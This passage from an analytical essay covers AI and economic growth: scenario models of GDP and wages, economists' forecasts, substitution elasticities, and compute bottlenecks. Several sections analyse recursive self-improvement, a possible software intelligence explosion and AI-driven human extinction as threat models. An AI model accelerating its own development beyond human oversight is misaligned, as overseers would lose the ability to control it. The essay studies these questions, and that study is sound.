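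Reassigning extinction's 1% probability to the case of 2% growth would raise the average gain in output only from 38% to 39%. Yet extinction lowers the expected value of a year of life by more than the two faster-growing outcomes together raise it. This comparison is sensitive to γ. With log utility, the gains from faster growth would be about one and a half times the loss from extinction.

Setting γ at 2 also excludes very good outcomes, because it caps the value of a year of life at 7, compared with 6 today. Trammell gives a reason to question such a cap, using the example of a society whose only product is horses. More horses make people better off, but no number of horses would give them the life of a middle-class American today. A limit on what people gain from existing products may not apply once new ones exist. If 15% growth brought inventions that made a year of life worth 12, the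 4% chance of such growth would add almost four times as much to expected welfare as the risk of extinction takes away.

GDP growth could also give no warning of either extreme. O'Neill and colleagues quote the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. On the favourable side, Trammell argues that measured growth could stay fairly low even after machines had taken over all work. GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product's output, weighted by spending. A new product gets little weight while few people can afford it, and an old one such as food gets little once it is cheap and plentiful. If a product takes 1% of spending, doubling its output every year adds only one percentage point to GDP growth. Most of the weight goes to products in between, which by definition are still fairly hard to make. But Trammell would find it strange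 if this weighting kept measured growth near today's rate indefinitely.

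## Scenario models and expert forecasts

When two forecasts come from different models, it's hard to tell whether they disagree because of the equations or the inputs. Some economists therefore run a single model several times with different inputs. Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, did this in September 2026 for the American economy up to 2030. Their publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI systems.

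An AI company published this estimate of what AI will do, and some of the estimate's inputs come from records of how people use Claude. The authors say the views are their own. They also publish the equations and an online tool, so anyone who distrusts an input can change it and see how the estimate changes.

### One model, three scenarios

The model is task-based, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers, and has no effect on jobs such as building, driving and cooking.

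In the middle scenario, AI can help with 30% of the economy's work by 2030, weighted by wages. People actually use it for 40% of that work. Where they do, the productivity gain is 0.45 as a logarithm, which means that the same effort gets 57% more done. Labour earns 60% of income, so the rise in TFP is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or about 3% by 2030. This is Hulten's theorem again, with much the same kinds of input as Acemoglu used. The inputs for the lowest scenario multiply to 0.7%, which is almost exactly his figure, although he allowed ten years for it.

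| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can help with in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
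| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model has growth of 2%, a labour share of 60% and unemployment of 3.8%.

From the modest to the extreme scenario, the share of work AI can help with rises 2.5-fold, the share of that work people use it for triples, and the productivity gain, in logarithms, rises from 0.30 to 0.80, so their product rises twentyfold. The TFP gain depends as much on adoption as on ability. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it as rarely as in the modest one, the same multiplication would give a TFP gain of about 5% instead of 14%.

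The starting values have some evidence behind them, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues estimate from Claude's usage records that AI could already help with 14% of work in mid-2026, and they judge from a Census Bureau survey of firms that people used it for about a tenth of that work. For the productivity gain, they start from field trials and results at leading firms, which show much smaller gains than the roughly fivefold gain another study estimated from conversations with Claude. If the higher estimate were right, even the extreme scenario would assume too small a gain.

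### The capital it would take

GDP rises much more than TFP because automation requires more capital, both to perform the automated tasks and to equip displaced workers in their new jobs. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of output, so the extra 56% is worth nearly two years of GDP. Almost all of it would have to be built between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, so the United States would have to invest roughly half of its GDP every year on top of the fifth or so it invests now. Foreign lenders could provide some of the money, but somebody would still have to make the chips and build the power stations.

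Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital expand faster than saving at historical rates would allow, but argue that AI runs mostly on computing equipment, which investors worldwide finance and firms can install in a year or two. Computing equipment also earns back its cost faster than a building does, so the actual cost of the expansion would be lower, though firms would have to replace the equipment sooner. The model has only one kind of capital, so it doesn't include this difference.

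If capital responds a third as strongly in the model, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%. Average wages then end up 9% lower than they would be without AI, instead of 10% higher, because scarcity raises the price of machines' services. Even this version requires extra investment of about a third of GDP a year. The extreme scenario therefore probably exaggerates how fast output could rise by 2030, even if AI became as capable and as popular as it assumes.

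Growth of 15% a year also couldn't last in this model, because AI never moves beyond cognitive work. If AI went on to do all of that work with the same productivity gain, and workers moved freely to other jobs, the paper's equations would put output at about 2.3 times its no-AI level. At 15% a year from 2030, output would reach that level in about four years, and growth would then return to normal.

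### Who gets the extra output

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI. Capital owners get nearly all of the additional output, and their income is 81% higher than it would have been. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to whoever owns the machines, even if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the worker.

Workers' outcomes also differ widely from the average. Pay falls 11.5% below its no-AI path in cognitive jobs but rises 34% above it in other jobs, because workers there have become relatively scarce. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would replace the income lost in cognitive occupations and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

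The faster pay adjusts, the less of the damage takes the form of unemployment. Cognitive wages would have to fall by 42% for firms to want to employ every cognitive worker. If they fell that far at once, unemployment among these workers would stay below 3%. The slow movement of workers between occupations also reduces output. By the paper's equations, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 44% higher than without AI if everyone could change occupations immediately, compared with 32% in the simulation.

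### Why research adds so little

In many of the models with explosive growth, automated research drives that growth. Yet in the extreme scenario, faster research makes technology only 0.6% better by 2030 than it would have been without AI.

This is because AI increases research in this model only by making the economy larger. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so when GDP is 32% higher, research effort is 32% higher too. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy, so this extra effort would eventually improve technology by about 10%. But most of that improvement would take decades. It would also make people more productive without making AI any better, so progress couldn't feed on itself.

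Korinek also co-wrote Davidson and Halperin's paper, in which growth can explode because better software and chips supply more AI labour. In the scenario model, by contrast, users who expect AI to speed up its own development must enter larger productivity gains by hand. Korinek and colleagues say the model cannot produce a singularity and that its research effect is probably a lower bound. The 0.6% figure is therefore not evidence that automated research would have little effect.

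### Outcomes outside the model

Robots don't improve rapidly in any of the three scenarios, which is the main reason the scenarios end in 2030. They also leave out catastrophic risks, political conflict, business cycles and financial crises. People who lose their jobs in the model don't cause further job losses by spending less, so unemployment in the extreme scenario could be too low. The model also leaves out any improvement in machines at the tasks they already did before 2024, which works in the opposite direction.

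Korinek and Suh's 2024 scenarios go further, because in some of them machines eventually learn every task. A policy paper by Anthropic cites their work for scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse. Average wages rise in all three of the 2026 scenarios, largely because 38% of workers have jobs that AI can't do. If machines could do those jobs too, labour would no longer be scarce there, and the wage gains could disappear.

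In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart with even more extreme outcomes, including one path to a singularity and another to human extinction. The chart is useful because it includes possibilities that a model limited to 2030 and to office work leaves out. But it doesn't explain what would put the economy on either path, while Korinek and colleagues' equations at least show how their inputs lead to their results.

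They assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. All three start from the same position in mid-2026 and differ little until after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. However, unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

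### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to see which scenario people find most likely. They asked which of eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, AI would be able to do by 2030, and how much people would use it. They then ran the model separately on each complete set of answers. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

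The researchers didn't ask anyone in the survey about GDP, so this result isn't a public forecast of it. The result also depends heavily on how they asked about AI's abilities. The typical cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. But when the researchers asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was only 27% of their hours. Using 27% would put AI's reach at about 17% of the economy's work, below even the modest scenario.

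### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast growth directly and to estimate how likely different rates of AI progress were. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid participants for their time.

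The sample of economists is small and unusual. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, which made little difference, but weighting can't correct for a greater interest in AI among those willing to spend a day on the subject.

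Everyone considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
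- In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, overall and assuming the rapid scenario.

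| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if machines could do most human work better than people by 2030, the median economist would expect growth of 3.5% two decades later. The United States grew faster than that between 1951 and 1973. The median economist also saw a 10% chance that growth in this scenario would be above 7%, and a 10% chance that it would be below 1%.

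### Comparison with official projections

These forecasts are lower than those of the explosive-growth models but higher than most official ones. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' 2.5% for 2025–29 with nine other forecasts. Eight, including those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Federal Reserve, are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. For 2045–49 the researchers found only two comparable forecasts, of 1.3% and 1.6%.

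The economists also expect faster productivity growth than the CBO does, with TFP growing by 1.2% a year in 2025–29 rather than 0.8%. If AI accounted for the whole difference, its effect would be more than five times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year. But the economists may differ from the CBO for other reasons, such as their views on immigration or trade.

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year for 25 years ends up about 25% larger than if it had grown by 1.6%. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid AI progress would raise GDP in 2050 by about a further 25%, from $43.7 trillion on the economists' overall forecast to $54.7 trillion.

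### Why the forecasts given rapid progress are so low

The economists mention slow adoption most often in their explanations, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mention shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some think rapid AI progress could itself reduce growth by causing social unrest.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, since AI may reach the abilities in the rapid scenario only at the end of that period. It is a weaker reason to expect little extra growth in 2045–49, when firms would have had 15 years or more to adopt the technology.

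The survey asked about growth in only two periods, so output could double between 2030 and 2045 without affecting either answer. But the economists' forecasts of household income make it unlikely that some of them expect such a boom. If progress is rapid, they expect the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050, only 7% more than in their overall forecast. A large boom would be consistent with that figure only if most households gained very little from it.

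Comparing the scenario model with the survey over the same five years, 2025–29, helps to locate the disagreement. The model's average growth is about 2.3% in the modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 7.9% in the extreme one. The economists forecast 3.3% growth with rapid progress, which is lower than in the substantial scenario, even though rapid progress includes capable robots and the substantial scenario doesn't.

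The economists' forecasts of AI use are much closer to the model's. They expect generative AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. In the model's substantial and extreme scenarios, people use AI for 12% and 30% of work. Hours and tasks are different measures, and a task that AI does alone takes up no working hours. Even so, the economists seem to expect almost as much AI use as Korinek and colleagues assume, but far less growth from it.

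Similarly, Karger and colleagues find from the survey itself that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, not about how soon it will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued, by contrast, that forecasters mostly disagree about AI's abilities. According to a thread about the survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variance is between AI scenarios.

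A rough calculation shows how the share can be so low. Economists give rapid AI progress a 14% chance and think it would raise growth in 2025–29 by about one percentage point. That contributes about 0.12 to the variance of their growth forecasts (0.14 × 0.86 × 1²). The total variance is about 2.2, judging by the spread of their combined forecasts, so the pace of AI progress accounts for around 5% of it.

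The low share therefore depends on the economists' view that capable AI would change growth only a little. If they expected rapid progress to bring 7.9% growth, as in the extreme scenario, the same calculation would attribute about 60% of the variance to the pace of AI progress. If they expected 15% growth under rapid progress in 2045–49 instead of 3.5%, and still gave rapid progress a 14% probability, their average growth forecast would rise from 2.5% to about 4.1% a year.

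The survey asked each economist only once and closed in February 2026, so it can't show whether economists are becoming less sceptical.

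## The two quantities that decide between the models

Economists who agree on how capable AI will become can expect very different growth from it. Much of the difference comes from two numbers: the elasticity of substitution σ between abundant and scarce work, and the return to research, which is how much technology improves when research effort doubles. Growth speeds up slowly if both are low, as in Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation, but can explode before machines do all the work if both are high.

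### How well can abundant work replace scarce work?

Most evidence on σ comes from substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. Economists measure how many more machines per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of machines.

Jones and Tonetti cite three estimates of this elasticity. Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined earlier studies and argued for an average of 0.3. Young (2025) got 0.4 to 0.5 from a production function with capital, labour and the goods that firms buy from one another. Oberfield and Raval (2021) got 0.5 to 0.7 from data on American manufacturing.

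Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these figures. When wages rise, firms rely more on the tasks that machines already do and also automate more tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, but σ covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit and choose 0.3. Other economists use the same kind of evidence as if it measured σ itself. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and *GATE* uses 0.61. If Jones and Tonetti are right, those values are probably too high.

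Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is what American businesses pay for computers. Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has become far more plentiful. A falling share is consistent with a σ below one, but the size of the fall doesn't suggest a σ of 0.3. Suppose computing power per unit of output rose a thousandfold after 2000 while computers kept doing the same tasks. With a σ of 0.5, their share would have fallen to about a thousandth of its old level, whereas the actual fall would imply a σ of about 0.95. A much lower σ fits only if computers also took on many new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti believe they did.

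Past data may also be a poor guide to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, points out that Oberfield and Raval's estimates concern traditional capital, not AI. A loom can only weave, but a single AI system may learn thousands of tasks, so AI could replace workers much more easily than looms did. That could push the elasticity between capital and labour above one without changing σ between tasks, since cheap bookkeeping would still be no substitute for roof repair.

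The estimates also come from fairly small changes in prices. A hospital can manage with 10% fewer nurses by buying better monitors, but probably not with 90% fewer, so σ could be lower when the change is large. It could be higher if businesses had decades to redesign the work. σ also depends on how finely an economist divides the economy. A restaurant can't replace cooking with washing-up, but its customers can buy ready meals, so σ may be low between tasks in one business and higher between the products of different businesses.

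Past growth can't settle the matter, because we can infer only the automation rate divided by 1−σ from it. In Jones and Tonetti's data, technology made labour more effective by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. If people hardly improved, automation accounts for nearly all of that. Machines then took over about 1.6% of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.3, but only 0.7% if σ is 0.7. In both cases, automation would have to speed up by the same factor for growth to reach 30% a year, so a higher σ doesn't by itself bring an explosion closer.

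The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, matters more when AI is very good at some tasks and useless at others. In that case, a σ well below one favours the weak-link models, while a σ near one favours Davidson and colleagues' threshold of 13% of tasks, which assumes a σ of one. If σ is above one, growth could explode even if people kept doing some tasks forever.

Tracking spending on tasks that AI has made much cheaper would be the most direct way to narrow the range. If the price of translation fell by 90% relative to other work, relative spending on it would fall by 80% at σ = 0.3 and by 68% at σ = 0.5, but would triple at σ = 1.5. Economists would need data on prices and quantities for individual tasks, including translation that companies do in-house, over enough years for customers to find new uses.

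### Will any tasks stay human?

As long as people keep some essential tasks, the share they keep matters as much as σ. If machines can do unlimited amounts of the other tasks and displaced workers are equally productive in the tasks that remain, cutting the human share from 50% to 38% raises the ceiling on output as much as raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5.

Much of the work people would keep longest is physical. Views on robotics range from no rapid progress before 2030, which Korinek and colleagues assume, to general-purpose robots by around that year, which Bayesian Investor forecasts.

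Physical work may lag because AI has less data to learn it from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the "narrow" abilities that help improve AI from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. A computer can check thousands of attempts to speed up a program in an afternoon, which nobody could safely do with attempts to lift a frail patient. AI might therefore become better than people at improving algorithms while the shortage of data holds it back elsewhere. Progress in AI software could then accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. To see whether this is happening, economists would need to know how many physical tasks robots do more cheaply than people in ordinary workplaces, which they can't learn from robot demonstrations.

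### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

The standard measurement of research returns comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020). They divided the growth rate of technology in a field by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher is achieving less. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as it did in the early 1970s.

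The same figures give the return to research. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. The return was therefore about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers. The return for the economy as a whole is only about a third. Output per researcher can therefore fall a lot even when the return is high, if the technology is improving fast enough.

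For AI software, the critical value is one if AI does all the research while running on a fixed number of chips. Progress accelerates above that value.

Tadepalli collects published estimates of this return. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) studied computer chess, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) studied computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied both vision and language models. The last column shows what each central estimate implies if AI does all the research and doubling research effort at any given moment doubles the rate of progress at that moment.

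| Estimate | Return to research | Range | Pace of progress after efficiency has doubled ten times (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.24 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.6 |
| Vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.2 |
| Vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4.2 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 26 |

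Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above one. If the chess estimate applied to AI research, progress would slow to a quarter of its initial pace, whereas with the language-model estimate it would speed up to 26 times that pace.

Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software has improved. Tadepalli cites one estimate that the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed score on a science test falls about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for all stages of AI development.

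Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from innovations that save more when a company uses more computing power. Only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale.

If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, tenfold annual progress implies a return of 2.7, and 9% annual progress implies a return of 0.1. The low figure is probably too pessimistic, because companies already own enormous numbers of chips, and innovations could bring gains at that scale. But it suggests that some past software progress came from buying more hardware. If so, a feedback loop with a fixed number of chips would be weaker than the other estimates imply.

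The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Staff counts often include salespeople and managers, and they leave out the chips that researchers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include those chips and estimate that research inputs and software efficiency have both tripled each year. They therefore get a return of one.

A return clearly below one would mean that software research alone can't cause an explosion, leaving only the slower loops through chip design and the wider economy. A return clearly above one would favour a rapid software explosion, provided that nothing else limits research. AI companies already have much of the data that would help estimate the return, such as how much computing power they have used to train each model since 2024 and how many of their employees do research.

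### Will AI research run short of computing power?

A company's AI researchers would have to share its chips for their experiments, however many of them there were. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into the final training of its models.

How much limited computing power holds back research depends on how easily researchers can substitute for it, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If researchers and computing power are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even unlimited researchers could only double research effort with computing power fixed. If the elasticity is one or higher, adding researchers can increase research effort without limit.

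Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so how far the companies shifted towards computing should show how well it replaces researchers. When they measure computing by the number of calculations, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that computing and researchers replace each other easily.

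They also count how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies didn't replace the experiments with researchers, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

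If the higher estimate is right, a software explosion depends on whether the return to research is above one. Under the lower estimate, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible. They lean towards the lower estimate because the higher one changes when they account for the size of the largest models, which shouldn't happen if calculations are the right measure.

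But the lower estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu knew how computing was divided between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. In effect, this holds constant the number of large experiments, whose importance they are trying to measure.

Companies might get around the limit with smaller experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over to large ones, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. But that gain happens only once, so to sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

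A company could measure the elasticity by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to reveal the elasticity. If both inputs are equally important, twice as many researchers raise research effort by 33% when the elasticity is 0.5 and by 47% when it is 2.58, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times as many researchers would raise it 1.8-fold at the lower elasticity and 4.6-fold at the higher one.

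### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies say that a feedback loop has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI can't yet design and develop its successor alone. It also says that the company's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

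Anthropic has since built an index of research automation. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", although Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

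All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the index. A hundredfold increase may start from almost nothing, and an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported gain of about four times. In the companies' own tests, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fails at complex debugging.

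Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If the return to research is one, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate.

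Companies have roughly tripled their research inputs each year, and software efficiency has tripled too. If they stopped adding inputs, better AI would have to triple research effort every year to keep up that pace. Seven points at 15% each would roughly do that. From the productivity gains that engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised research effort by only about 9% since coding agents appeared, which wouldn't quite double it in a year. So AI is probably speeding up research, but not by enough to sustain an acceleration. They think the effect is getting stronger.

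This conclusion could easily change. The table keeps their other numbers and varies only how fast software has improved, using estimates that they cite.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% is already enough. But research inputs may have recently grown fivefold a year, because so much more computing is going to AI coders. If so, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply a lower return, and the threshold would rise to about 23%.

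Company spending is a reason to think 9% is too high. Older studies imply that one more point on the index is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers. If companies spend efficiently, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers. To get 9%, the share would have to be between 30% and 60%. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If so, either engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the older studies understate the value of better AI, or companies should be using far more AI workers. Publishing the share would help to show which of these explanations is right.

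A loop that became strong enough could later weaken. AI may help most with improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making programs run more efficiently on existing chips. If those programs already reach half of the chips' maximum performance, their efficiency can at most double. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls only by about half. Such limits would make the acceleration temporary.

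In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calculation very loose. They are least certain about how strongly better AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A randomised trial in which some research teams used older models and others used newer ones would measure AI's effect on algorithmic progress more reliably than asking engineers how much faster they feel.

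## What economic data and market prices show so far

Outside the AI companies, economists look for AI's effect first in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. In the United States, it has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

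A single quarter's productivity figure deserves little weight, because revisions can be as large as the whole effect economists are looking for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first gave growth of 1.4% for the second quarter, and the bureau has since raised that to 2.1%. It also raised its growth estimates to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to a Polish news report, Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

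### More equipment or better technology

Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment or when a factory runs two shifts instead of one. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore estimate total factor productivity (TFP) and adjust it for utilization, meaning how hard firms work their staff and machines.

From early 2023 to mid-2026, output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year, one percentage point faster than between 2005 and 2022. But growth in total factor productivity (TFP) rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%, according to Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*. Most of the other 0.8 points of the increase in labor productivity growth came from investment and utilization. During the computer boom of 1996–2004, TFP grew by 2% a year.

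The most recent figures are weaker still. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows that unadjusted TFP rose by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026. Utilization rose by about 1.5%, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%. The fall probably doesn't mean that technology got worse. Quarterly readings swung from +2.4% to −2.2% within the year, and the series dates from August, before BLS revisions that will probably raise it a little.

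The 1990s are a reason not to dismiss AI's effect on productivity based on this evidence. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth. At the end of 2025, the estimated chance that the economy was in a fast period was 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996. With data only up to 1997, the model couldn't clearly identify the boom that had already started.

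Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates the acceleration to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, and notes that Americans had been starting more businesses and changing jobs more often since the pandemic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also think the acceleration mostly reflects earlier causes. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* calls the data too thin to settle the question. But Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, wrote in March 2026 that newly revised figures were showing signs of gains from AI.

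If AI were responsible for the speed-up in productivity, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson finds a positive relationship between AI use and the speed-up across sectors, but it is too weak to rule out chance. Leaving out retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI, more than doubles the correlation, though he admits that dropping an observation because it doesn't fit is risky. Li finds that professional services contribute more to growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education do not, even though they also use a lot of AI. Economists at Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI use and productivity, according to Fortune (2026), although companies reported a median gain of about 30% in two uses.

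### What the building boom adds to GDP

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it productively, because a new data centre counts as output when it is built. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to piece together its effect from spending on software, buildings and computers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) emphasise in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that data centres are central to that accounting.

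Data-centre investment adds less to GDP when the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so American GDP rises by only $40 million. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, make this adjustment for the whole country. They find that the buildout contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that its contribution varied a great deal from quarter to quarter because surges in imports offset much of the investment.

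Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The increase is about 1% of American GDP. If half of it paid for imports, it would add roughly half a percentage point to growth, about a quarter of the economy's 2.1% growth in the year to mid-2026. The true figure could be lower, because some of the money goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI, and some of the increase only covers higher prices for memory chips. Some of the builders and electricians would also have worked on other projects without this investment.

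None of this shows that AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP that year whether or not the centre ever earns any money.

### From code to finished software

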